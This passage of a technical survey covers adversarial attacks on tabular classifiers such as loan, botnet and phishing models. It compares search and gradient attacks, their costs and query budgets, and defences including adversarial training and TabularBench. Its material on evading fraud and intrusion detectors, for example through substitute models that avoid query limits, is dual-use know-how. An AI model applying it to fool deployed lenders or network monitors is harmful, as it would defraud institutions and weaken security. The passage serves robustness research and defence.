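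| Dataset | CAPx, shorter test | MoEvA2, shorter test | CAPx, longer test | MoEvA2, longer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans (LCLD) | 45.2% | 19.4% | 56.6% | 69.4% |
| Network traffic | 83.8% | 63.4% | 94.4% | 95.6% |
| Medical devices | 97.8% | 95.2% | 97.4% | 97.0% |
| Water treatment | 91.2% | 89.0% | 90.4% | 90.0% |
| Water distribution | 25.6% | 3.8% | 28.8% | 28.0% |

These are success rates, so higher figures are better for the attacker. CAPx did better on every dataset in the shorter test. In the longer one, MoEvA2 beat it by almost 13 points on the loans and about one point on network traffic, and the other three results were nearly equal. The near-ties are weak evidence in the argument about constraints, because the two water datasets had only linear constraints that the researchers had learned from the data. The loans have the most demanding relations of the five datasets, and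 a long enough search was clearly better there.

CAPX, the version for many rows, wasn't compared with MoEvA2 because the researchers judged that search would take too long. CAPX succeeded on only 2.9% of unseen loans, and the two methods it was compared with succeeded on none. The instalment rule helps to explain the low success rate. Cutting a loan with 1% monthly interest by 500 lowers the instalment by 16.61 if the term is 36 months but by 11.12 if it is 60 months, so no single change to the loan amount and instalment is valid for both loans.

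### Cyclic refinement with a diffusion model

*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARDIFF, a method that alternates between attacking a row and repairing it. CARDIFF takes a few PGD steps, then passes the row to a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise from data. The diffusion model moves the row back towards realistic data, and at each step CARDIFF also nudges the row to reduce the constraint violation. Repeating this cycle gives PGD a chance to recover any misclassification that the repair has undone, unlike running a solver once at the end.

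They tested it on LCLD, with six relations, against three other gradient attacks. They didn't include MoEvA2.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Average constraint violation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| C-PGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CARDIFF came closest to satisfying the constraints, but its average violation is still 1.8. That average doesn't show how many rows are valid, since 99 valid rows and one with a violation of 180 would give the same figure. The robust accuracy probably counts invalid rows as successful attacks, because plain PGD appears to do well here but produced no valid loans in the 2021 experiments. If so, the table shows that CARDIFF reduces violations, but not how often it produces a valid adversarial example. The method also needs smooth constraints, so it has to approximate "if … then" rules.

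### Which attack to use

An attacker who can obtain scores but not gradients has to use search or another method that works from scores, whatever the constraints look like. When gradients are available, the list of constraints is the best guide. Evolutionary search is the better choice when:

- the relations include equations that the attacker can't solve for one mutable feature;
- hundreds of inequalities link the features, as in CTU-13;
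- a program checks validity without showing how close a row is to being valid;
- the model's gradients may be masked.

A gradient attack such as CAPGD is the better choice for a neural network when there are few relations, or when a repair can compute the dependent columns. It is especially promising when many numerical features each have a small effect on the prediction, as may be true of the intensive-care data. Judging by the shorter test of CAPx, a gradient attack is also favoured when the attacker can run only a few thousand evaluations per row.

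Anyone measuring a model's robustness should run both search and gradient attacks. In the 2024 comparison, MoEvA2 alone would have missed 480 successful attacks, and CAPGD alone would have missed 1,310. The choice among the newer gradient attacks is less clear, because no published comparison seems to test CAPGD, CaFA, CAPx and MoEvA2 on the same models with the same constraints and budget. CTU-13 would be the most useful dataset to start with, especially if the test included FENCE and rewrote the two packet equations so that CAPGD could repair them.

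## Computational cost and how to reduce it

Running both a search and a gradient attack takes little more time than running the search alone, because the search takes most of the time. MoEvA2 creates thousands of candidates for each row and has to run the model on every one. This limits how many rows researchers can test. It may also tempt them to cut the search short, which can make a weak model look robust.

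### Queries, constraint checks and sorting

*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* gives a simple formula for the number of times that MoEvA2 queries the model:

queries per row ≈ generations × children per generation

The usual 100 generations of 100 children require 10,000 queries for one row and 10 million for 1,000 rows. The first population adds almost no queries because it consists of identical copies of a single row. In 2021, MoEvA2 needed 1,000 generations for the botnet data, which amounts to 100,000 queries per row if each generation has 100 children.

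MoEvA2 also computes the constraint penalties for each candidate. For 10,000 candidates, that means 100,000 penalties on the loan data, which has ten relations, and 3.6 million on CTU-13, which has 360. Sorting the candidates into Pareto fronts takes on the order of 275,000 comparisons per generation, or 27.5 million over 100 generations. Neither step requires a query, so an attacker can do both without contacting the lender.

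How much of the computation goes to scoring candidates rather than sorting them depends on the size of the model. The loan network from 2021 has about 5,700 weights, so scoring 10,000 candidates takes roughly 57 million multiplications, about twice the number of comparisons in the sorting. The botnet network has about 55,000 weights, so it takes roughly 550 million. These counts are only a rough guide to running time, because computers can do many such operations at once, but a faster sorting method would probably help only with very small models.

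### Running times

Ghamizi and colleagues report that CoEvA2, the 2020 attack on a bank's overdraft model, took about 24 days for 4,000 requests on about six processor cores, or 8.6 minutes per request. They kept the population at 40 to limit the running time.

Simonetto and colleagues ran MoEvA2 on 32 cores in their 2024 comparison on 20 neural networks, and it took between 48 and 165 seconds per network. CAPGD, their gradient attack, took between one and nine seconds. BF*, the older search method, varied most, from 12 seconds to almost three hours.

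The paper doesn't state how many rows each of these times covers, but its other figures allow an estimate. CAPGD succeeded on about 6,730 rows, all outside CTU-13. If the number of rows was the same for each of the 15 networks outside CTU-13, this total and the drops in their accuracy imply slightly under 1,000 rows per network. The CTU-13 test set contains only about 400 botnet rows, so the CTU-13 times can't cover more than that.

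If these estimates are right, MoEvA2 took between 0.07 and 0.18 seconds per attacked row on the phishing, loan and intensive-care data, and between 0.25 and 0.40 seconds on the CTU-13 botnet data. The CTU-13 rows probably took longer because they have far more features and constraints.

CoEvA2 therefore took roughly 5,000 times as long per row as MoEvA2. It created about 20 times as many candidates (20 in each of 10,000 generations) and ran on about a fifth as many cores, which together account for a factor of about 100. The remaining factor of about 50 probably comes from the bank's 500-tree forest model and from differences in the software. The gap is weak evidence about whether Pareto ranking is faster than a weighted sum.

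Simonetto and colleagues also describe CAPGD as 75 times faster than MoEvA2. That figure holds for their most favourable case, a phishing model on which CAPGD took 1 second and MoEvA2 took 75. Over all 20 networks, CAPGD took 73 seconds and MoEvA2 took 1,696, so CAPGD was about 23 times faster.

### What more generations buy

In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues measured how MoEvA2's success rate changed with the number of generations. On the loan network, it succeeded on 95.45% of rows after 50 generations, 97.48% after 100 and 98.45% after 200. On the botnet network, it succeeded on 12.92% of rows after 100 generations, 99.48% after 500 and 100% after 1,000. Testing with only 100 generations would therefore have greatly overstated the botnet network's robustness.

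The 2023 study varied the number of generations and the number of children. The table gives the percentage robust accuracy after MoEvA2 alone for two of the three architectures, RLN and VIME. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Generations × children | Queries per row | Phishing, RLN | Phishing, VIME | Loans, RLN | Loans, VIME | Botnet, RLN | Botnet, VIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
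| 50 × 50 | 2,500 | 61.2 | 78.5 | 1.7 | 28.1 | 96.4 | 88.8 |
| 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 23.6 | 56.5 | 0.6 | 26.9 | 94.0 | 40.8 |
| 100 × 200 | 20,000 | 16.2 | 36.8 | 4.2 | 30.8 | 30.3 | 8.8 |
| 200 × 100 | 20,000 | 15.4 | 35.3 | 5.3 | 31.5 | 24.1 | 6.0 |
| 200 × 200 | 40,000 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 7.6 | 33.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

On the botnet data, the third architecture, TabTransformer, kept a robust accuracy of 95.3% at every budget. RLN looked almost as robust after 10,000 queries per row, at 94.0%, but its robust accuracy was only 1.0% after 40,000.

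The 2024 study extended the search to 1,000 generations, this time as part of CAA, which runs CAPGD first. RLN's robust accuracy on the botnet data fell from 94.0% at 100 generations to 24.1% at 200 and 0.0% at 1,000. TabTransformer and STG hardly changed, ending at 95.1% and 95.3%. High accuracy after 1,000 generations still does not prove robustness, but the longer search showed differences between models that the standard 100 generations did not.

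In Simonetto and colleagues' figures, raising the number of generations from 100 to 1,000 lowered robust accuracy by more than one percentage point on 12 of the 20 models, including all five phishing models and all five intensive-care models. One phishing model went from 11.0% to 0.3%. However, they write that extra generations lowered the robust accuracy of only four models.

A practical test is to double the number of generations and see whether robust accuracy keeps falling. If it does, the figure reflects the length of the search more than the model's robustness. The test takes little compute on a sample of rows, and it would have exposed the problem with RLN immediately.

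### When a longer search does worse

Oddly, the attack on the RLN and VIME loan models in the table became weaker as it ran longer. Robust accuracy rose from 0.6% at 10,000 queries to 7.6% at 40,000 for RLN, and from 26.9% to 33.2% for VIME. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* describes the effect of a larger budget on the loan models as insignificant, but the change for RLN is far larger than the variation between runs. CAA showed a similar pattern against the TabTransformer loan model in 2024, with a robust accuracy of 7.9% at 100 generations and 10.5% at 1,000.

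The most likely explanation is that the search finds valid adversarial examples but loses them before the last generation, which its selection step allows. Constraints that are equations make this more likely. In the 2023 study, only 31.7% of the altered rows in MoEvA2's output for the TabTransformer loan model satisfied one equation, and 8.2% satisfied another. If few of the surviving candidates are valid, the search can easily lose the last valid one.

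The 2021 loan network did not show this decline, at least up to 200 generations. If the search saved the successful adversarial examples it found, robust accuracy could never rise as the search continued, so running it longer might waste computing time but would not make the attack less successful.

### How CAA saves time

CAA saves time by leaving the search for the rows that need it. It works as follows:

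1. Set aside the rows that the model already misclassifies, because there is nothing to attack.
2. Run CAPGD on the rest.
3. Check which results are valid adversarial examples within the perturbation budget.
4. Run MoEvA2 on the rows where CAPGD failed, and check those results in the same way.
5. Combine the successes from both attacks, and keep the original row wherever both failed.

If CAPGD succeeds on a share s of the rows, the total time is approximately

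time for CAA ≈ time for CAPGD + (1 − s) × time for MoEvA2

The first version of CAA, from 2023, ran the older gradient attack C-PGD before CAPGD. On a TabTransformer loan model, the two gradient attacks took under three seconds and left 56.7% of the rows for MoEvA2. MoEvA2 alone took 126 seconds on the full set, so the formula gives about 74 seconds for CAA, and the measured time was 73 seconds. The 2024 version dropped C-PGD because the improved CAPGD had made it redundant.

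The next table adds up the 2024 running times, in seconds, over the five networks for each dataset.

| Dataset | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA | CAA compared with MoEvA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 14 | 474 | 218 | 54% less |
| Loans (LCLD) | 14 | 351 | 186 | 47% less |
| Intensive care (WiDS) | 16 | 306 | 223 | 27% less |
| Botnet (CTU-13) | 29 | 565 | 639 | 13% more |
| All | 73 | 1,696 | 1,266 | 25% less |

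The often-quoted speedup of "up to five times" comes from the RLN loan model, where CAA took 10 seconds and MoEvA2 took 50. The typical speedup is much smaller. In the 2023 timings, the same architecture showed a nearly tenfold speedup, from 54 seconds to 5.5, although that paper also claims only a factor of five.

CAA saves no time on CTU-13 because CAPGD fails on every row (s = 0), so MoEvA2 still has to attack them all and the time spent on CAPGD is wasted. CAA took 9 to 25 seconds longer than MoEvA2 on each botnet network, which is more than CAPGD's own running time. The additional checks may account for some of the difference.

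For similar reasons, CAA saves less time on models trained to resist attacks. After adversarial training, the RLN loan model from 2023 took 52 seconds to attack with CAA and 59 with MoEvA2 alone. This is a drawback for anyone testing defences, because the better a defence works against the gradient attack, the closer CAA's running time comes to that of a full search.

A user could avoid wasting time on CAPGD by running it on a small sample first. If it fails on all of, say, 50 rows, it is unlikely to succeed on more than a few per cent of the rest, and the user can go straight to the search. For CTU-13 this would save only seconds per network, so it would be worthwhile mainly for larger jobs or slower gradient attacks.

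CAA is at least as thorough as MoEvA2 alone, apart from chance differences between runs, because it still runs the full MoEvA2 search on every row where CAPGD fails. But that search can still need more than 100 generations, as the botnet results show.

### Stopping early

MoEvA2 runs for a fixed number of generations even if it succeeds in the first few. It could stop at the first success instead, since checking for one takes almost no extra computation.

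In the 2021 results of Simonetto and colleagues, MoEvA2 had succeeded on 84% of the loans after 12 generations, 95.45% after 50 and 97.48% after 100. If the search on each loan stopped as soon as it succeeded, the average search would last about 20 generations instead of 100, even if every success came at the last possible moment (generation 12 for the first 84%, generation 50 for the next group, and so on). This would save about 80% of the queries without losing any successes.

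Early stopping would save less time on models that are harder to fool. After Simonetto and colleagues defended the loan network by retraining it or adding extra constraints, MoEvA2 needed 100 generations to reach the same 84%. On the botnet network, the search would still have run through the first 100 generations for about 87% of the rows. Early stopping and CAA thus save the most time in similar cases, so using both would save less than their separate savings combined.

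Stopping the search at the first successful adversarial example is enough to measure robust accuracy, because each row counts once. Finding the smallest possible change, or confident misclassifications for retraining, requires continuing the search.

Giving up on a row because the search hasn't succeeded yet is riskier. On the botnet network, nearly all the searches that failed within 100 generations would have succeeded by generation 500. A better rule would be to give up only if the score has stopped falling. Even that rule could fail on a random forest, whose score can stay constant for a long time and then drop.

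Ghamizi and colleagues saw signs that CoEvA2 could also have stopped much sooner. On the requests where it eventually succeeded, it satisfied the constraints after about 100 generations, and they suggest that 200 may be enough for well-chosen requests. Stopping at 200 instead of 10,000 would have cut the running time from 24 days to about 12 hours. However, they don't report how many requests had a successful candidate by generation 200, so stopping then might have lost some of the successes.

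### Parallel evaluation

The searches on different rows are independent, so they can run on different cores. Within each search, the model can evaluate all the children in a generation in one batch. The generations have to run one after another because each starts from the survivors of the last.

This sets a minimum time for attacking a single row. If all 32 cores were busy in the 2024 experiments, a core took a little over two seconds to attack one loan for the fastest loan models, and at least eight seconds to attack one botnet row. More cores would let more rows run at once but would not shorten these times. With the RLN loan model, CAA reached the point where more cores would not help. CAPGD left only about two rows for the search, so most of the cores would have been idle, and the whole attack took 10 seconds, while the formula above predicts between one and two.

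Larger generations make better use of parallel hardware. In the 2023 experiments, 100 generations of 200 children and 200 generations of 100 children both used 20,000 queries, but the first setting needs half as many sequential steps. It was slightly less effective on the phishing and botnet data. The largest difference in the table is for RLN on botnet traffic, where robust accuracy was 30.3% with the larger generations and 24.1% with the smaller ones. On the loan data, the larger generations did slightly better. A researcher with plenty of hardware and little time could reasonably choose the larger generations.

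Parallel evaluation reduces waiting time but not the number of queries, which is what matters for an attacker who has to send every candidate to someone else's model.

### Query limits on a deployed model

Ten thousand queries are easy to run on a researcher's own computer but would stand out on a live system. The bank's overdraft model processed about 400,000 requests in 30 months. At that rate, the queries for a single row would equal more than three weeks of the bank's traffic. CoEvA2 generates 200,000 new candidates per row, which would equal 15 months of traffic. Even an automated service that answered one request per second would take almost three hours to return 10,000 scores, and any reasonable limit per customer would stop the attack long before then.

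The protection a query limit gives depends on the model. MoEvA2 reduced the RLN phishing model's robust accuracy to 61.2% with 2,500 queries per row and to 23.6% with 10,000. On the RLN loan model, 2,500 queries reduced robust accuracy to 1.7%. The undefended loan network from 2021 would have been vulnerable to even fewer queries, since 12 generations of 100 children use only 1,200. A limit of a few dozen applications per customer would allow far fewer queries than any of these attacks used.

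Invalid candidates are a second obstacle. In the 2021 threat model, an attacker can submit a row only if it satisfies the domain constraints. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* describes a system that quarantines any row that breaks a constraint and returns a rejection. MoEvA2, however, queries the model with every candidate, including loans with the wrong instalment. Such a system would return no useful score for those invalid rows, and a series of impossible applications from one customer would be an obvious warning sign.

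The attacker could check the constraints first and send only the valid candidates. This would save queries, but the search would have no scores for the invalid candidates that it might later repair. It is not known how much this would weaken MoEvA2, but researchers could find out by hiding those scores in an experiment.

Another option is to avoid querying the target during the search. The attacker trains a substitute model, runs the attack on that and submits only the finished row, hoping it also fools the target. The 2023 study tested this with substitutes trained on all of the target's training data, on 10% of it, or on separate data of the same kind. Models with ordinary training were vulnerable in all three cases on the phishing and loan data, but every model resisted on CTU-13. The transferred attacks failed completely without the domain constraints, so the attacker also had to know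 these. For a lender, limiting queries blocks the direct search but not an attacker who has similar loan data and knows how an instalment is calculated.

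## Robustness benchmarks and adversarial training that use the search

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, because the attack may miss adversarial examples. Suppose a model correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 rows, and valid adversarial examples within the budget exist for 700 of those. Its true robust accuracy is 20%, but a search that finds adversarial examples for only 500 of the 700 gives 40%. Adding a second attack can lower that figure but never raise it. Confirming the true value requires an exact method that proves no such example exists for the remaining rows.

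Results for a random forest trained on the loan data show how loose the bound can be. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, the forest recognised 64.6% of the bad loans before any attack and 27.5% after CAA. CAA's gradient stage can't run on a forest, so this attack was MoEvA2 alone. When the researchers instead tested the forest on adversarial examples that CAA had made for VIME, a neural network, its robust accuracy fell to 6.5%. The direct search had therefore missed valid adversarial examples for at least a fifth of the bad loans, so much of the forest's apparent robustness on this dataset came from the weakness of the search.

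Tests of defences have the same problem. A defence can lower an attack's success rate by removing adversarial examples or by making them harder to find, but only removing them protects a model against a better attack.

### Retraining on the examples that the search finds

The most common defence is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. Ghamizi and colleagues tried this on the bank's overdraft model in 2020. CoEvA2 had succeeded on 8.45% of the requests, but it failed under similar conditions after they retrained the forest on the examples it had produced. This is encouraging, but they tested the retrained model only against the attack that had supplied its training examples.

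In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues repeated the idea with MoEvA2 on four datasets. They worked as follows:

1. Take the training rows that the model correctly assigns to class 1, such as bad loans or botnet traffic.
2. Run MoEvA2 on them with a small budget, and keep one successful candidate per row.
3. Retrain the model with these candidates included.
4. Attack the test rows with a budget four times as large.

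For the loan, malware and phishing data, the budget was 0.05 in training and 0.2 in the test. For the botnet data, the budgets were 1 and 4, respectively. The larger test budget keeps the defender from training on exactly the changes the attacker will make.

The table gives MoEvA2's success rate in per cent. "XOR features" are a second defence, explained below.

| Model | No defence | Retrained | XOR features | Both |
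|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, network | 97.48 | 85.20 | 80.43 | 77.23 |
| Botnet, network | 100 | 0.8 | 0 | not tested |
| Loans, forest | 41.51 | 3.90 | 19.73 | 0.77 |
| Botnet, forest | 5.41 | 4.67 | 6.63 | 4.67 |
| Malware, forest | 39.30 | 37.69 | 28.52 | 28.98 |
| Phishing, forest | 31.89 | 22.14 | 20.99 | 15.94 |

Retraining almost completely protected the botnet network, where MoEvA2 then succeeded on about three of 389 rows. It protected the loan network much less, and the attack still succeeded on 85.20% of loans. Retraining with 94,000 examples, about three times as many, lowered that rate only to 82.00%.

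One possible reason is that good and bad loans overlap much more than ordinary and botnet traffic. A network trained on traffic can move its decision boundary away from the botnet rows without misclassifying much ordinary traffic, whereas a loan network would have to reject many good applicants to do the same. But the loan forest was trained on the same kind of data, and the attack's success rate against it fell to 3.90%. Either retraining made the forest more robust than it made the network, or it made the forest harder to search. Attacking the retrained forest with examples made for a neural network would help distinguish these explanations.

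Retraining hardly helped the malware forest. The number of programs that fooled it fell from 514 to about 493 out of 1,308.

### Can cheaper examples do the job?

MoEvA2 is slow, so training on examples from a faster attack would be convenient. Simonetto and colleagues tested this on the loan network with C-PGD, their first gradient attack. They used only training loans on which both attacks had succeeded, so that each version of the network was trained on the same number of adversarial examples.

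| Examples used for retraining | MoEvA2's success rate | C-PGD's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.48% | 9.85% |
| C-PGD's | 94.90% | 8.78% |
| MoEvA2's | 85.20% | 2.70% |

Adversarial training on MoEvA2's examples gave better protection than training on C-PGD's, even against C-PGD. Training on C-PGD's examples slowed MoEvA2 in its early generations, but the benefit shrank as the search continued. A test with a short search would therefore have overstated the protection from this low-compute defence.

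C-PGD's examples satisfy the domain constraints, but dropping the constraints would take even less computation. *On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi et al., 2023) studied that option by comparing training on realistic and unrealistic examples for text classification, botnet detection and malware detection. The unrealistic examples protected a model as well as the realistic ones in some cases, but brought only a limited improvement in others. Anyone who trains on unrealistic examples therefore still needs a realistic attack to check whether the training worked.

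### A defence made of extra columns

The second defence in the 2021 study adds new columns to the table, each calculated from two existing features. Let m₁ and m₂ be the average values of features x₁ and x₂ in the training data. The new feature is

f = (m₁ ≤ x₁) XOR (m₂ ≤ x₂)

XOR, or "exclusive or", gives 1 if exactly one of two statements is true and 0 otherwise. A new domain constraint requires the column to match this formula.

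Suppose the average loan is 15,000 and the average income is 70,000. An applicant who earns 40,000 and asks for 15,500 is above the average loan but below the average income, so the new column, f, is 1. If an attack cuts the loan to 14,500, both values are below average, and f must change to 0 or the row is invalid. The formula has no useful gradient, and a genetic search has to find the right values for the loan and f together.

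Simonetto and colleagues built these columns from pairs of the mutable features that mattered most to each model, and report that the models remained about as accurate on ordinary data. On the loan network, C-PGD's success rate fell from 9.85% to zero. MoEvA2's success rate fell on every model except the botnet forest, where it rose slightly.

However, each new column is determined entirely by the other features, so an attack could change the loan and the income, then calculate the column instead of searching for it. CAPGD already has a repair step of this kind for the instalment. In a live system the attacker wouldn't need the step, because the lender would compute the column from the application.

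The 2021 test assumed that the attacker knew about the new features and constraints, but the paper reports no MoEvA2 run that recalculated the columns. Against the undefended loan network, MoEvA2 changed the prediction for 99.90% of the loans and succeeded on 97.48%, a gap of 2.4 points. With the XOR features, the figures were 93.33% and 80.43%, a gap of 12.9 points. For roughly one loan in eight, the search found rows that changed the prediction, but none that were also valid and within the budget. Recalculating the columns might make some of these rows valid, but it would also change the model's scores, so not all of them would become successes.

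The perturbation budget may also have contributed. The paper's formula for the number of pairs appears to select five features of the loan data, which form ten pairs. Each feature belongs to four pairs, so if one feature crosses its average, four columns flip between 0 and 1. Those flips alone produce an L2 distance of 2, ten times the budget of 0.2. For the botnet data, the formula appears to select 19 features, so one crossing flips 18 columns and produces a distance of √18, or about 4.24, just over the budget of 4.

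If k of n selected features cross their averages, k(n − k) columns flip. This number is zero only when none or all of the features cross, and is otherwise smallest when one feature crosses or all but one do. The paper doesn't say whether the distance included the new columns. If it did, the budget would have ruled out almost every crossing, even for an attack that recalculated the columns perfectly. Including them would be a mistake, since the attacker never edits those columns and a human reviewer might never see them.

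A fair test would recalculate the new columns for every candidate and leave them out of the distance. Any remaining protection would come from the model itself, which might have learned to use those columns in a way that makes it harder to fool. Without such results, the fall from 100% to 0% on the botnet network is weak evidence that the defence works.

### TabularBench

The Luxembourg group didn't carry the XOR features over into its benchmark, *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024). The paper covers only adversarial training and synthetic data, arguing that other types of defence have failed once attackers knew about them and adapted.

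TabularBench covers the phishing, loan, intensive-care, botnet and malware data and the same five neural architectures as the group's comparison of CAPGD and MoEvA2. The researchers trained each architecture with and without adversarial training, and with and without synthetic rows, producing more than 200 models. They attacked each model with CAA at a budget of 0.5, using ten iterations of CAPGD and 100 generations of MoEvA2. A public leaderboard ranks the models, and others can download them or submit new ones.

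The table shows robust accuracy, in per cent, without synthetic data, first after ordinary training and then after adversarial training. Higher figures are better for the defender.

| Architecture | Phishing | Loans | Intensive care | Botnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9 → 56.7 | 7.9 → 70.3 | 45.9 → 65.1 | 95.3 → 95.3 |
| RLN | 10.8 → 56.2 | 0.0 → 63.0 | 60.9 → 66.6 | 94.1 → 97.1 |
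| VIME | 49.5 → 69.8 | 2.4 → 10.4 | 50.3 → 52.1 | 40.8 → 94.0 |
| STG | 58.0 → 90.0 | 53.6 → 12.1 | 63.8 → 45.2 | 95.3 → 95.1 |
| TabNet | 11.0 → 91.8 | 0.4 → 0.0 | 5.3 → 58.4 | 0.0 → 0.2 |

(For STG on the intensive-care data, the paper's summary table gives 50.3 before adversarial training. The 63.8 comes from its detailed results, and a later study found almost the same value.)

After ordinary training, STG was the most robust architecture on the phishing, loan and intensive care data, and tied for first on botnet traffic. Adversarial training changed the ranking, and TabTransformer and RLN, which had been among the easiest loan models to fool, became the most robust. On the malware data, every model kept a robust accuracy of at least 92% with or without adversarial training. The paper calls these models completely robust, but a failed attack doesn't prove that.

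The paper also states that adversarial training improved robustness in every case, but its figures show several declines. The largest is for STG on loans, mainly because the retrained model recognised only 15.6% of the bad loans before any attack, compared with 66.4% for the ordinary version. The attack flipped similar shares of the bad loans that each version had recognised, 22% for the retrained model and 19% for the ordinary one.

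### A model that rejects everyone

The STG result points to a weakness in how the benchmark measures robustness. Robust accuracy counts only rows from the class an attacker wants to escape. A model that rejects every loan application therefore has a robust accuracy of 100%, because no change can get an application accepted.

One such model, a TabNet trained on the loan data with adversarial examples and synthetic rows, had perfect robust accuracy but labelled every loan as bad. Less extreme cases are easier to overlook. TabNet's robust accuracy of 91.8% on the phishing data is the highest in the table for that dataset, but its accuracy on ordinary addresses, both phishing and legitimate, was only 70%. STG had a robust accuracy of 90.0% and an accuracy of 86% on ordinary addresses, so it is the better choice for most purposes.

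In a 2024 version of the leaderboard, the top STG model for botnet traffic had a robust accuracy of 98.3%, but only 1.3% of the connections it flagged belonged to a botnet. The ordinary STG model had a robust accuracy of 95.3%, and 98.2% of the connections it flagged belonged to a botnet. Users can see this difference because the leaderboard also displays measures other than robust accuracy. A better ranking would set each model's threshold to allow the same share of false alarms before comparing robust accuracy.

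This scoring also affects one of the paper's main findings, that accuracy on unaltered rows and robust accuracy are correlated after adversarial training. On the loan data, the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.76. But both measures count only bad loans, so models that accept everyone score near zero on both, and models that reject everyone score 100%. This produces a correlation without making any useful model more robust.

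### Synthetic rows and attacks without constraints

TabularBench includes six ways to make synthetic training rows. Five use generative models, which learn to imitate the real data. The sixth, Cutmix, takes two rows of the same class and swaps half of their features at random. Half of each training batch was real and half synthetic.

The effect of synthetic data depended heavily on the combination of architecture, dataset and generator. With adversarial training, synthetic rows from the generator TVAE raised VIME's robust accuracy on loans from 10.4% to 66.1%, while its accuracy on all ordinary loans fell only from 65.1% to 62.8%. For RLN on the same data, rows from another generator, GOGGLE, lowered robust accuracy from 63.0% to 32.0%. At least one kind of synthetic data helped in 16 of the 20 combinations of architecture and dataset, and Cutmix was the best choice in seven, despite being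 the simplest.

Synthetic data could also help without adversarial training. Cutmix raised TabNet's robust accuracy on phishing from 11.0% to 89.3%, although accuracy on ordinary addresses fell from 94.6% to 86.0%. Simonetto and colleagues also attacked the phishing models with a budget of 5, ten times the usual one. The best TabNet model trained with both synthetic data and adversarial training stayed above 40% robust accuracy, while TabNet with adversarial training alone dropped to zero.

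The benchmark also includes an attack that ignores domain constraints, and the invalid rows it produces are discarded during evaluation. On the botnet data, the ordinary TabNet model recognised 96.1% of the botnet rows both before and after this attack, but none after the constrained version. On the loan data, the unconstrained attack had almost no effect on any model. Like the constrained results, these figures are upper bounds, but they are so much higher that they would lead a user to choose the wrong model.

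### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models predict from labelled rows given as context, without updating their weights for a new task. In 2025, *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tested TabPFNv2 and TabICL with up to 10,000 context rows. It left out the botnet and malware data because the models accept at most 500 features. The attacker could see the weights and the context but change only the row under attack, with a perturbation budget of 0.5.

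The table gives the percentage of rows from the attacked class that each model recognised, before and after CAA.

| Model | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| STG | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |

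The foundation models were about as easy to fool as XGBoost and much easier than STG, the most robust of the nine models in the study. The search stage made the attack much stronger. On phishing, TabICL's robust accuracy was 82.9% under CAPGD alone and 20.2% when the MoEvA2 search was added.

CAPGD can't attack boosted trees, so the XGBoost figures also directly measure how well MoEvA2 performs against them. The search fooled XGBoost on about 85% of the bad loans that the model had recognised, compared with 57% for the random forest. On phishing the rates were 83% and 50%. The forest did worse than XGBoost only on the intensive-care data. Random forests' relatively high resistance to MoEvA2 therefore doesn't extend to all tree ensembles.

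Attacks through a substitute model worked here too. Adversarial examples that CAA made for VIME on the loan data reduced TabPFNv2 to 9.9% and TabICL to 8.8%, about as low as direct attacks did. An attacker can also build a copy of the foundation model from other data. With a copy that used only a tenth of the target's context rows, the attack reduced TabPFNv2 to 36.9% on the intensive-care data, close to the 30.8% of a direct attack. The same approach was much weaker on the loan data, where it left TabPFNv2 at 46.0%.

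### Defending the context instead of the weights

The study proposes a defence called adversarial in-context learning (AICL), which leaves the model's weights alone and changes the rows in its context:

1. Split the context into five parts.
2. Attack the rows in one part while the model uses the other four as context.
3. Replace the attacked rows in the context with their altered versions, keeping the correct labels.
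4. Do the same for the other parts, then split the context again and repeat, for up to 20 rounds.

Each attack starts from the clean version of a row, so the changes don't accumulate across rounds and stay within a budget of 0.3. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned the weights on adversarial examples, which is closer to ordinary adversarial training. They tried both methods with examples from CAA and with examples from CAPGD alone. The table shows robust accuracy after CAA, in per cent.

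| Model and data | No defence | AICL, CAA examples | AICL, CAPGD examples | Fine-tuning, CAA examples | Fine-tuning, CAPGD examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, loans | 9.0 | 41.2 | 14.7 | 12.0 | 12.8 |
| TabPFNv2, phishing | 25.2 | 69.4 | 25.9 | 31.2 | 31.8 |
| TabPFNv2, intensive care | 30.8 | 51.5 | 42.5 | 31.1 | 25.7 |
| TabICL, loans | 10.2 | 39.6 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 4.3 |
| TabICL, phishing | 20.2 | 75.6 | 31.0 | 22.6 | 16.8 |
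| TabICL, intensive care | 30.5 | 54.7 | 50.3 | 32.2 | 14.8 |

AICL with CAA examples was the best defence in every row and reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly. The largest drop was from 83.6% to 81.5%, for TabICL on the intensive-care data. The paper suggests that changing the context works better than fine-tuning because these models rely more on context than on their weights for a new task. AICL with CAPGD examples did worse than fine-tuning for TabPFNv2 on phishing, although the paper claims that AICL beat fine-tuning in all cases.

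That case also shows that training and testing with the same gradient attack can make a defence look much stronger than it is. AICL with CAPGD examples raised TabPFNv2's robust accuracy under CAPGD from 47.6% to 94.7%, but its robust accuracy under CAA was 25.9%, practically the same as with no defence.

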